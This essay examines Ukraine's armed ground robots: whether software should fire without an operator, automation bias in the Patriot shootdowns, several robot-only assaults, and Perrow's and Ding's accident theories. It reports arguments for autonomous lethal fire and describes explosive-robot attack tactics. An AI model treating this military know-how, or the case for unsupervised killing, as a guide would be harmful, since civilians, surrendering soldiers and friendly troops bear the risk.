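Under Scharre's damage factors, the damage an armed robot's mistake could do depends heavily on the person at the trigger. For example, the software of a stationary robot with 300 heavy machine-gun rounds, fired five at a time, might mistake friendly soldiers for Russians.

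| Factor | A person authorizes each burst | Software fires alone |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent hazard | A heavy machine gun aimed at people | The same |
| Time before correction | The gun stops after each burst | Until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition |
| Speed of engagement | As fast as the operator can judge each target | As fast as the turret can turn and fire |
| Ammunition at risk per decision | 5 rounds | Up to 300 rounds |
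| Reach | A sector about 1 kilometer deep, though stray bullets travel several times as far | The same, or more if the robot also drives itself |

If the operator wrongly approves one burst and then sees the mistake, the robot has fired five rounds. If the software fires a burst every three seconds and a supervising operator stops it after 11 seconds, the robot has fired four bursts, or 20 rounds. Without a link, the operator couldn't stop the robot, and it could fire all 60 bursts in about three minutes.

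This weapon is small compared with a bomber, and its limited field of fire contains much of the harm. A sector 90 degrees wide and 1 kilometer deep covers about 0.8 square kilometers. But Scharre also considers weapons that target people to be more hazardous to civilians than those that target only vehicles or equipment. And 100 robots with the same flaw would carry 30,000 rounds between them.

Letting the operator veto shots would be of limited help, because the operator may not have time to object. Suppose the software shows a target and fires three seconds later unless someone objects. If the picture and the veto each take half a second to transmit, the operator has two seconds to look and decide. An operator responsible for four sectors could easily be watching another one. If the gun fires only with permission, the operator can take as long as they need, though the target may escape.

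### The case for unsupervised fire

The link to the operator is a serious weakness for armed robots. According to Bidochko, Starlink often lacks the upload capacity for continuous video from a combat robot, even without jamming. If a robot has replaced the infantry at a position and stops firing because it loses the link, the Russians may walk past. Software that could fire without a link would keep the position defended.

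The crew of an armed robot that stays in one place can control it through a fiber-optic cable instead of a weak radio link. The cable stops snagging once the robot is in place, though shelling can still cut it. For defensive positions, jamming is therefore a better reason to change the link than to remove the operator.

Ambushes require long waits as well as a working link. NV reports that combat robots typically remain in position for two to three days. The turret alerts the operator to possible targets, so nobody has to watch a screen all that time, and the operator can still authorize the shot. Software that fires on its own would have an advantage over an operator mainly against people who appear very briefly. A soldier running at 4 meters per second crosses a 6-meter road in 1.5 seconds. If the operator needs one second to react and the link adds another, the soldier will have crossed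 before the robot fires. But a target that appears so briefly is also one of the hardest to identify correctly.

The argument is strongest for shooting down drones. At 100 kilometers per hour, an FPV drone first seen 150 meters away arrives in 5.4 seconds, and link delay and aiming can use up most of that time. Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka, who heads the robotic systems service of the Da Vinci Wolves Battalion, wants a mobile weapon with autonomy to counter FPV drones, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *DDAC 2026*. Automated turrets such as the Khyzhak already target FPV drones. A mistake may destroy a Ukrainian drone rather than kill a person, although bullets that miss could still hit someone when they fall. An operator can set the hours and the part of the sky in which the turret may fire, and keep it from aiming at the ground.

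Machines have already attacked people without human supervision. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer's confirmation that about two years earlier, ten autonomous quadcopters flew toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They killed two Russian soldiers. This was a one-off test that used aircraft rather than ground robots.

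### The case against

International humanitarian law forbids attacks on people who have clearly surrendered. Software deciding whether to fire would have to recognize raised hands, a dropped rifle or a man too badly wounded to do either. During an assault in 2025, Russian soldiers held up a cardboard sign to show they were surrendering. A human understands such a sign immediately, but a program trained to find people may detect only that several people are approaching.

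Civilians also live near the front. The Insider reported that a drone spotted a 77-year-old woman who had left her village on crutches and fallen by the roadside, and Ukrainian soldiers sent a robot to fetch her. A thermal camera would have shown her as a warm shape beside the road, much like a soldier lying in wait. The two cyclists who pulled a stuck robot out with a rope would also have looked like attackers. Olena Kryzhanivska, a defense analyst, told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting robots decide to kill because children and elderly people still live in these areas.

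Friendly troops are also at risk. An interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes cases in which software misidentified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the people involved concluded that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. The interviewee describes this as a matter of safety more than ethics, which suggests that the policy could change if the software became more accurate.

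Greater accuracy would not remove all the objections. Software might become better than a tired operator at telling uniforms apart but still fail to identify what a frightened person is trying to do.

### Automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns

A human at the trigger prevents such mistakes only by checking the software's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. In two well-known examples from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense crews shot down friendly aircraft.

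On March 23, a Patriot system near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The jet did not respond to the battery's electronic identification request. British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognizing general threats instead of false alarms, and they lacked a full picture of the airspace because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They fired, killing both airmen. On April 2, another Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a missile, and the resulting attack killed the pilot.

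The Tornado's crew died even though a person had authorized the shot. The US Defense Science Board later found that Patriot crews had learned to trust the system's software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged only nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a rare error was likely eventually.

An operator of an armed robot could fall into the same habit after hundreds of correct alerts. Suppose the software wrongly marks one person in 100 as an enemy. If the operator catches 90 percent of these errors, the robot will fire on one person in 1,000 by mistake. If the operator grows used to agreeing and catches only half, it will fire on one in 200, five times as many, even though the software and the rule about human approval are the same.

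Robot crews have one advantage over the Patriot crew, who believed a missile was coming toward them. An operator 10 kilometers away can hold fire and accept the loss of the robot. Holding fire is harder if Ukrainian soldiers are depending on the gun or the operator has several other alerts to answer.

### The accident record

None of these robot cases involves a gun that fired on its own side or a robot that ran out of control. But most of the accounts come from the units that carried out the missions or the companies that sell the machines, so they are a poor guide to how often such accidents happen.

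Equipment trouble is better documented. Only five of 13 manufacturers passed a live-fire test held by the 3rd Assault Brigade and the Snake Island Institute, according to Ukrainska Pravda. The newspaper also reports that driving and firing can loosen bolts and damage electronics, so crews inspect their robots after every mission. A loose turret could send bullets away from where the operator aimed.

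People may have little time to intervene when a weapon malfunctions, as an accident with an older system shows. In 2007, an automatic anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during an exercise on a South African training range and killed nine soldiers, even though people all around it could see that something was wrong.

NC13's published figures do not include how often its weapons malfunction. Tucha reports more than 60 assault and special operations in nine months, 103 sabotage missions and over 400 strikes. The unit also claims to have saved 6,000 lives, by which Makar means the people whom robots replaced on strike missions. His example is a dugout that would take up to eight soldiers to attack. At eight people per strike, 400 strikes would account for 3,200, so the larger figure must include other missions or bigger groups. To judge the guns' safety, readers would also need counts of false alerts,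 jams, lost links and shots at the wrong target.

Combat videos leave out much of the decision to fire. Business Insider notes that the 3rd Army Corps' footage shows the Droid firing at a target outside the picture, so viewers cannot tell what it hit. Edited clips may also omit the minutes before a shot, when someone decided who the target was, and any times the operator decided not to fire.

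## Assaults by many robots at once: interactions among machines, crews and jammers

When a brigade attacks with many robots, each crew depends on the other crews as well as on its own link and gun. The crews' radios may interfere with one another, their routes may cross, and one robot may be unable to start until another has finished. Perrow expects failures to interact in unforeseen ways under these conditions. How fast those failures spread depends on how closely planners tie the steps together and whether soldiers are waiting behind the robots.

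### Lyptsi, December 2024

On December 20, 2024, a spokesperson for the National Guard's Khartiia Brigade said the brigade had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots and FPV drones instead of infantry, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*.

Accounts differ on the size of Ukraine's first all-drone assault. In the Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), an officer with the callsign Mathematician put it at around 30 drones and fewer than 100 people. A Wall Street Journal report, reposted in Low's *Ukraine's All-Robot Assault On Russian Positions Signals New War Phase* (2025), gives about 50 aerial drones and five ground robots. Every machine had its own operator. By Mathematician's figures, the attack needed roughly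 three people per machine.

Soldiers unpacked the five robots at different spots in the snow, some several miles behind the front. One robot fired a machine gun at the Russian position while another, loaded with explosives, drove up to it and exploded. The explosion also knocked down trees that had hidden the position from aerial drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's First Robot-Only Assault*. The Russians responded with mortars, small arms and FPV drones but destroyed nothing.

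Mud did more damage. A sergeant says in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones* that an explosive robot got stuck on the way in and a gun robot on the way back. In *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment*, US Army analyst Boyer (2025) counts two machines as lost to the mud, but a planner told the Kyiv Independent that a stuck robot was later recovered. After the robot assault, infantry moved in and secured the position.

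### How the parts of the assault affected one another

The crews rehearsed three times, partly because their drones were jamming each other. Any two transmitters might interfere, and *n* machines form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five machines form 10 pairs, 30 form 435, and 55 form 1,485. Most pairs cause no trouble, but planners cannot know which ones will without checking.

The brigade assigned communication channels and launched the robots from separate places to keep their signals apart. If planners divided 30 machines into five groups of six, each with its own frequencies, only 75 pairs would share a frequency.

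Each robot traveled with an aerial drone that relayed its signal and gave its operator a view from above. The robot's own camera is at about knee height, a lieutenant told the Journal. An operator who lost the drone could lose both the signal link and the wider view. When a robot lost contact with its drone, another drone took over. Crews at different posts also watched a shared video feed, so losing one reconnaissance drone could have affected several crews.

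Even with all these cameras, the operators had only indirect information. The Journal could not tell from the footage how successful the attack had been. Ukrainian soldiers found Russian bodies only when they went in.

One robot stuck in the mud held up others. The supply robots in the earlier example were more than eight minutes apart, but robots in an assault may travel much closer together. A robot following 50 meters behind at 10 kilometers per hour reaches a stalled leader in 18 seconds. The planners also feared that an early Russian strike could set off the explosive robots and destroy the whole force.

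The order of the steps also makes the robots depend on one another. Suppose a gun robot has 300 rounds and fires five every ten seconds to cover an explosive robot. The gun robot runs out after ten minutes. If the explosive robot is still in the mud then, it has to continue without cover or turn back.

| Failure | How far it spreads |
|---|---|
| A robot gets stuck on its own route | Stays local unless another robot was waiting for it |
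| A robot gets stuck on a shared route | Delays every robot behind it until they find a way around |
| An escort drone fails | Stays local if a spare takes over |
| A drone that serves several crews fails | Affects all of them at once |
| Two crews transmit on the same frequency | Either may lose control without knowing why |
| An explosive robot blows up early | Destroys machines nearby, immediately |

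These interactions make the assault complex, and some of its steps are tightly coupled. But the commander could still have called it off, losing some machines. Mathematician said that his superiors half expected to hear that the whole force had been wiped out. They could accept that loss because no infantry were advancing alongside the machines.

Another account shows how robot failures can put soldiers at risk. *Russian men v Ukrainian robots* (Tucker, 2025), a report for The Times, describes a Khartiia assault with more than five ground robots, which may be the one at Lyptsi. One robot dropped two anti-tank mines into a Russian trench line and withdrew before they exploded. The infantry who followed suffered casualties on the way. Soldiers also had to retrieve two robots by hand, one stuck in a rut and the other out of power. They could have left the robot without power and lost only a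 machine, but they did not want the Russians to capture it.

### The surrender of July 2025

In July 2025, the 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a dugout in the Kharkiv region that its infantry had been unable to storm. An aerial drone struck first. Then a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines drove in and exploded, according to Trench Art's *An All-Robot Ukrainian Assault Team Terrorized Russian Troops Into Surrendering*. A second robot was on its way when two survivors held up a cardboard sign asking to surrender.

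An aerial drone led them toward Ukrainian lines. Washington Monthly (2026) reports that a Ukrainian soldier approached only once they were lying face down. The Insider adds that infantry waiting about 5 kilometers away then occupied the position without firing a shot.

The two men lived because the brigade sent its robots one after another. The second robot was held in reserve, so after the first explosion its operator had time to see the sign and stop. If both robots had exploded together, the attack would have been harder to resist, but the crew would have had no time to accept a surrender.

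### The school in Kupiansk

The Lava regiment's attack in Kupiansk in February 2026 left less room for that. Russian soldiers were sheltering and storing ammunition in a thick-walled school, and had hung nets over its windows to keep out drones. Andrii Kopach, who later reported on the regiment's self-driving supply runs, sent ground robots instead. One carried rockets and others carried explosives, including a load of more than 500 pounds (about 230 kilograms), according to Deccan Herald.

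The robots set out at night in a snowstorm, which protected them from Russian drones. Their drivers controlled them from a distant city through relays. The rocket robot forced the defenders away from the windows, and two others then exploded in or near the school and set off the stored ammunition. The building collapsed on at least nine soldiers, and an aerial drone killed another who crawled out. Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* also puts the death toll at ten and quotes the unit as saying that dozens of planners, operators, mechanics and others supported the robots.

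Here the attackers wanted one explosion to set off another. Once the ammunition caught fire, no operator could stop the explosions, so before the robots reached the walls, people had to correct any mistake about who was inside. Losing a relay could have stopped the robots in time, but a stalled robot carrying 230 kilograms of explosives would still endanger the soldiers who later came to occupy the building.

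### Which assault was the first?

Khomenko's *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots, Video* reports that Zelensky announced on April 13, 2026, that Ukraine had taken an enemy position using only uncrewed machines "for the first time in the history of this war". Many readers thought he was describing a new battle, and RAND wrote in the headline of its commentary that robots had "just" captured a position.

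Zelensky was almost certainly describing the surrender of July 2025. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026) treats the two as the same event and quotes the 3rd Assault Brigade's post from that July that the operation "was carried out without infantry and without losses on our side". The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) quotes Zelensky using the same words nine months later. Experts told the newspaper that the announcement was mainly a publicity move. The Insider treats the two as separate events because infantry took part in July, but the matching sentence is better evidence than Zelensky's description of how the position fell.

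The claims to be first compete partly because they describe different achievements.

| Assault | Claimed as the first | What soldiers did on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptsi, December 2024 | Attack with ground robots and drones alone | Occupied the position afterward |
| Kharkiv region, July 2025 | Capture of a position by uncrewed machines alone | Took the prisoners and occupied the position |
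| Near Lyman, July 2026 | Air assault by robots alone | Held the ground during the wider operation |

Trench Art mentions an earlier, narrower attack in 2023, when a Ukrainian brigade drove a radio-controlled toy car full of explosives into a Russian bunker. None of the later assaults removed the need for infantry. According to Deccan Herald, most ground robots in combat last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them, and soldiers then have to hold the ground or at least change the batteries.

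### Operation Vivaldi

The third entry in the table was part of Vivaldi, a counteroffensive near Lyman by the Third Army Corps from March to October 2026. The 3rd Assault Brigade belongs to that corps. *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) describes Russian footage from July of a heavy bomber drone carrying a ground robot into action. Tucha reports that NC13, the brigade's armed-robot unit, used this method to deliver explosive robots.

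Airlifting a robot avoids hours of driving across muddy, mined ground, but the robot then depends on an aircraft as well as its own motor and control link. It may also have no safe way back, which hardly matters for a robot meant to explode but would be a serious problem for one meant to evacuate a casualty.

The corps also turned old Soviet armored personnel carriers into explosive robots. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian troops turn old APCs into unmanned bombs to breach Russian defenses* reports that two of them went into the Russian rear around Nove and Katerynivka. These carriers typically weigh 10 tons or more, so none of the small towing robots could move one that broke down on the only road.

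The corps' commander, Andrii Biletskyi, gave part of the credit to deception, saying that the Russians sent reserves to the wrong sector because they expected the main attack there (Revishvili, 2026, *Must-read*). The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) said that armored vehicles reached strong Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack because Ukraine had the upper hand in drones (Zoria, 2026, *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight*).

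In *Armored assaults aren't dead*, Axe (2026) reports that robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but infantry in armored trucks took and held the ground. The robots were therefore more tightly coupled to people than at Lyptsi. If a robot clearing a lane through a minefield stalls, the trucks behind it have to stop in the open, turn around among mines or drive on into them. Their crews might have an hour to sort this out when few Russian drones are overhead, but only minutes under normal conditions in the kill zone.

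The corps counted 277 square kilometers and 16 settlements retaken over four phases, h.ua reports. Axe's November account gives about 88 square kilometers (34 square miles). The mapping group DeepState confirmed the recapture of the three villages the corps claimed in the last phase, so that claim is better supported than the total area. Neither area figure measures the robots' contribution, since aircraft, deception and infantry also contributed to the gains.

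### The reported attack near Lyman

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had attacked near Lyman with 28 ground robots. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists two with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two anti-tank launchers each, and eight with explosives. The channels said Russian forces had repelled the attack but called it a worrying development.

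Defense Express cites no Ukrainian confirmation. The channels had reason to exaggerate the attack, since they said their own side had defeated it, and the list of weapons could still be wrong even though it is exact. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) accepts the report of the attack and credits Russian drones with defeating it.

If the number is right, the attack used more than five times as many ground robots as the Journal counted at Lyptsi. At Lyptsi's rate of three people per machine, it would have needed over 80 people for the ground robots alone. If the robots did fail, Russian drones might have hit them one at a time, or a jammer or a lost relay might have stopped many at once. The outcome on the battlefield would look similar, but the first would be a series of local losses and the second a common-cause failure.

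### Delta and the shared picture

An attack of this size is hard to coordinate by radio alone. If any two of 30 crews might need to talk, there are again 435 possible conversations, whereas a shared picture requires only one connection per crew.

Delta provides such a picture. It records completed missions and known mines, and according to Bidochko it now also lets units plan and track the missions of ground robots, aerial drones and naval drones in one interface. Third Army Corps officers say that with a shared real-time picture, a battle captain, the officer running the fight, can coordinate units directly instead of waiting for approval from superiors.

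Perrow's dilemma is that tight coupling requires central control, because small mishaps can escalate quickly, while complexity requires the people closest to the fault to make decisions. A shared picture eases this dilemma by allowing some of both. A driver who sees that the robot ahead has stalled can turn aside before reaching it, and a crew that loses its escort can look for the nearest spare.

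A driver's commands travel over the robot's own link, so crews could keep driving if Delta went down. They could fall back on radio, but they would work more slowly and know less about where everyone was. A unit that reached both Delta and its robots through the same Starlink terminal would lose both if that terminal failed.

A wrong entry on the shared map may be more dangerous than an outage, because everyone notices a blank screen. Suppose five crews each have an independent 5 percent chance of marking a friendly trench as Russian. The chance that all five make the mistake is about 1 in 3.2 million, so at least one crew will almost certainly object. If all five copy the same map entry, the chance that they are all wrong is 5 percent, and no crew will object. Crews can keep some of the protection of independent judgment by checking a target on their own video before they attack.

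Crews also need to talk to each other, even when they share software. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Defense One that ground robots need constant attention and that their operators must stay in frequent contact with the pilots of the drones above. The military declined to say how the crews at Lyptsi communicated, so their shared video may not have come through Delta.

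### Ding's alternative to normal accidents

Perrow looks for the cause of an accident in how the parts of a working system interact. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) looks years earlier, at how the software was bought and written. Armed forces often use a "waterfall" process in which they fix the requirements first, a contractor builds the system, and its users try it only near the end, when it is too late or too expensive to change much.

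Ding argues that this leads to accidents in three ways. Operators get confusing displays, developers never learn how the system will really be used, and known faults stay in place. In 1991, for example, a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The battery's timing error grew the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but gave the fix low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the system on for so long. Ding concludes that this was not a normal accident, because people understood the cause.

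The American warship *Vincennes*'s shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 is harder to classify. The crew believed that the aircraft was descending toward them when it was climbing, and all 290 people aboard died. The display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, although an engineer with combat experience had argued fiercely for including this during development. The omission fits Ding's theory. But the ship's computer may also have automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a distant Navy plane. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received the Navy plane's data. This looks like one of Perrow's unexpected interactions, though Ding replies that the developers should have foreseen the problem and added a warning.

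Ding partly accepts Perrow's normal accident theory. He agrees that it fits one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns well, because radars working close together created false missile tracks. He also suggests that bad development can leave an army with a complex, tightly coupled system.

Ding's positive example is Kessel Run, a US Air Force software team. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, its flight-planning program had trouble handling the number of flights, and the team fixed it within 12 hours using feedback from the people running the airlift. This is a single success, and Ding notes that a failure there would have had milder consequences than in his other cases. He doubts that continuous changes suit systems such as nuclear command and control. He examines no accidents that followed hasty updates, so his cases are not evidence of how common such accidents are.

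### Workshops that alter the robots

Ukraine's brigade workshops come close to what Ding recommends, because operators can report a fault directly to the engineers who will fix it. The Modern War Institute reports that these workshops adapt robots to the local ground on arrival and change their frequencies and software in response to new Russian jamming. A Khartiia sergeant said the brigade refines its systems after nearly every mission. After Lyptsi, for instance, Kopach concluded that the robots needed better suspension.

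From Ding's point of view, this should prevent many accidents, because nobody has to wait years for a new contract to fix an awkward control or a camera that clogs with mud. The mud at Lyptsi also supports Ding's view, since it was a familiar problem that engineers could work on.

Perrow's theory points to a risk in the same practice. A workshop's engineers know their own brigade's robots but not everything those robots will encounter. They might escape a Russian jammer by moving a robot to a frequency that a neighboring brigade's drones or a friendly jammer already uses. Each change makes sense locally, and the interference appears only when the two units work side by side.

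The number of versions of a robot also grows quickly as workshops modify it. Ten optional changes allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions, and testing each for an hour would take about 43 days without a break. No brigade would build them all, but a few dozen untested versions would be enough to surprise an operator. For example, one robot might stop when it loses its link, while another that looks identical retraces its route. Units do borrow robots from each other, and four of the six lost before the 33-day MAUL rescue came from neighboring units.

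Local versions of the software limit common-cause failures better than a single shared program does, because a bad change by one workshop stops only that brigade's robots. However, they make unfamiliar interactions more likely.

Bidochko reports that common standards already let more than 200 manufacturers supply something like a single fleet. Workshops could keep a few functions the same on every robot, especially how it responds when the link fails and what triggers its gun or explosives. Ding's caution about high-stakes systems applies to those functions too. Workshops could also log each robot's version and frequencies in Delta so that planners can find conflicts before an attack.

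None of the accounts of these assaults describes an accident caused by a workshop's changes, though units have little reason to publicize one. The best evidence about untested combinations still comes from Lyptsi, where the crews discovered in rehearsal, when they could stop and change channels, that the drones jammed each other. A workshop can reasonably send a robot out the night after fitting new wheels, but if it changes the robot's radio, it should first test the robot alongside the other units' drones.
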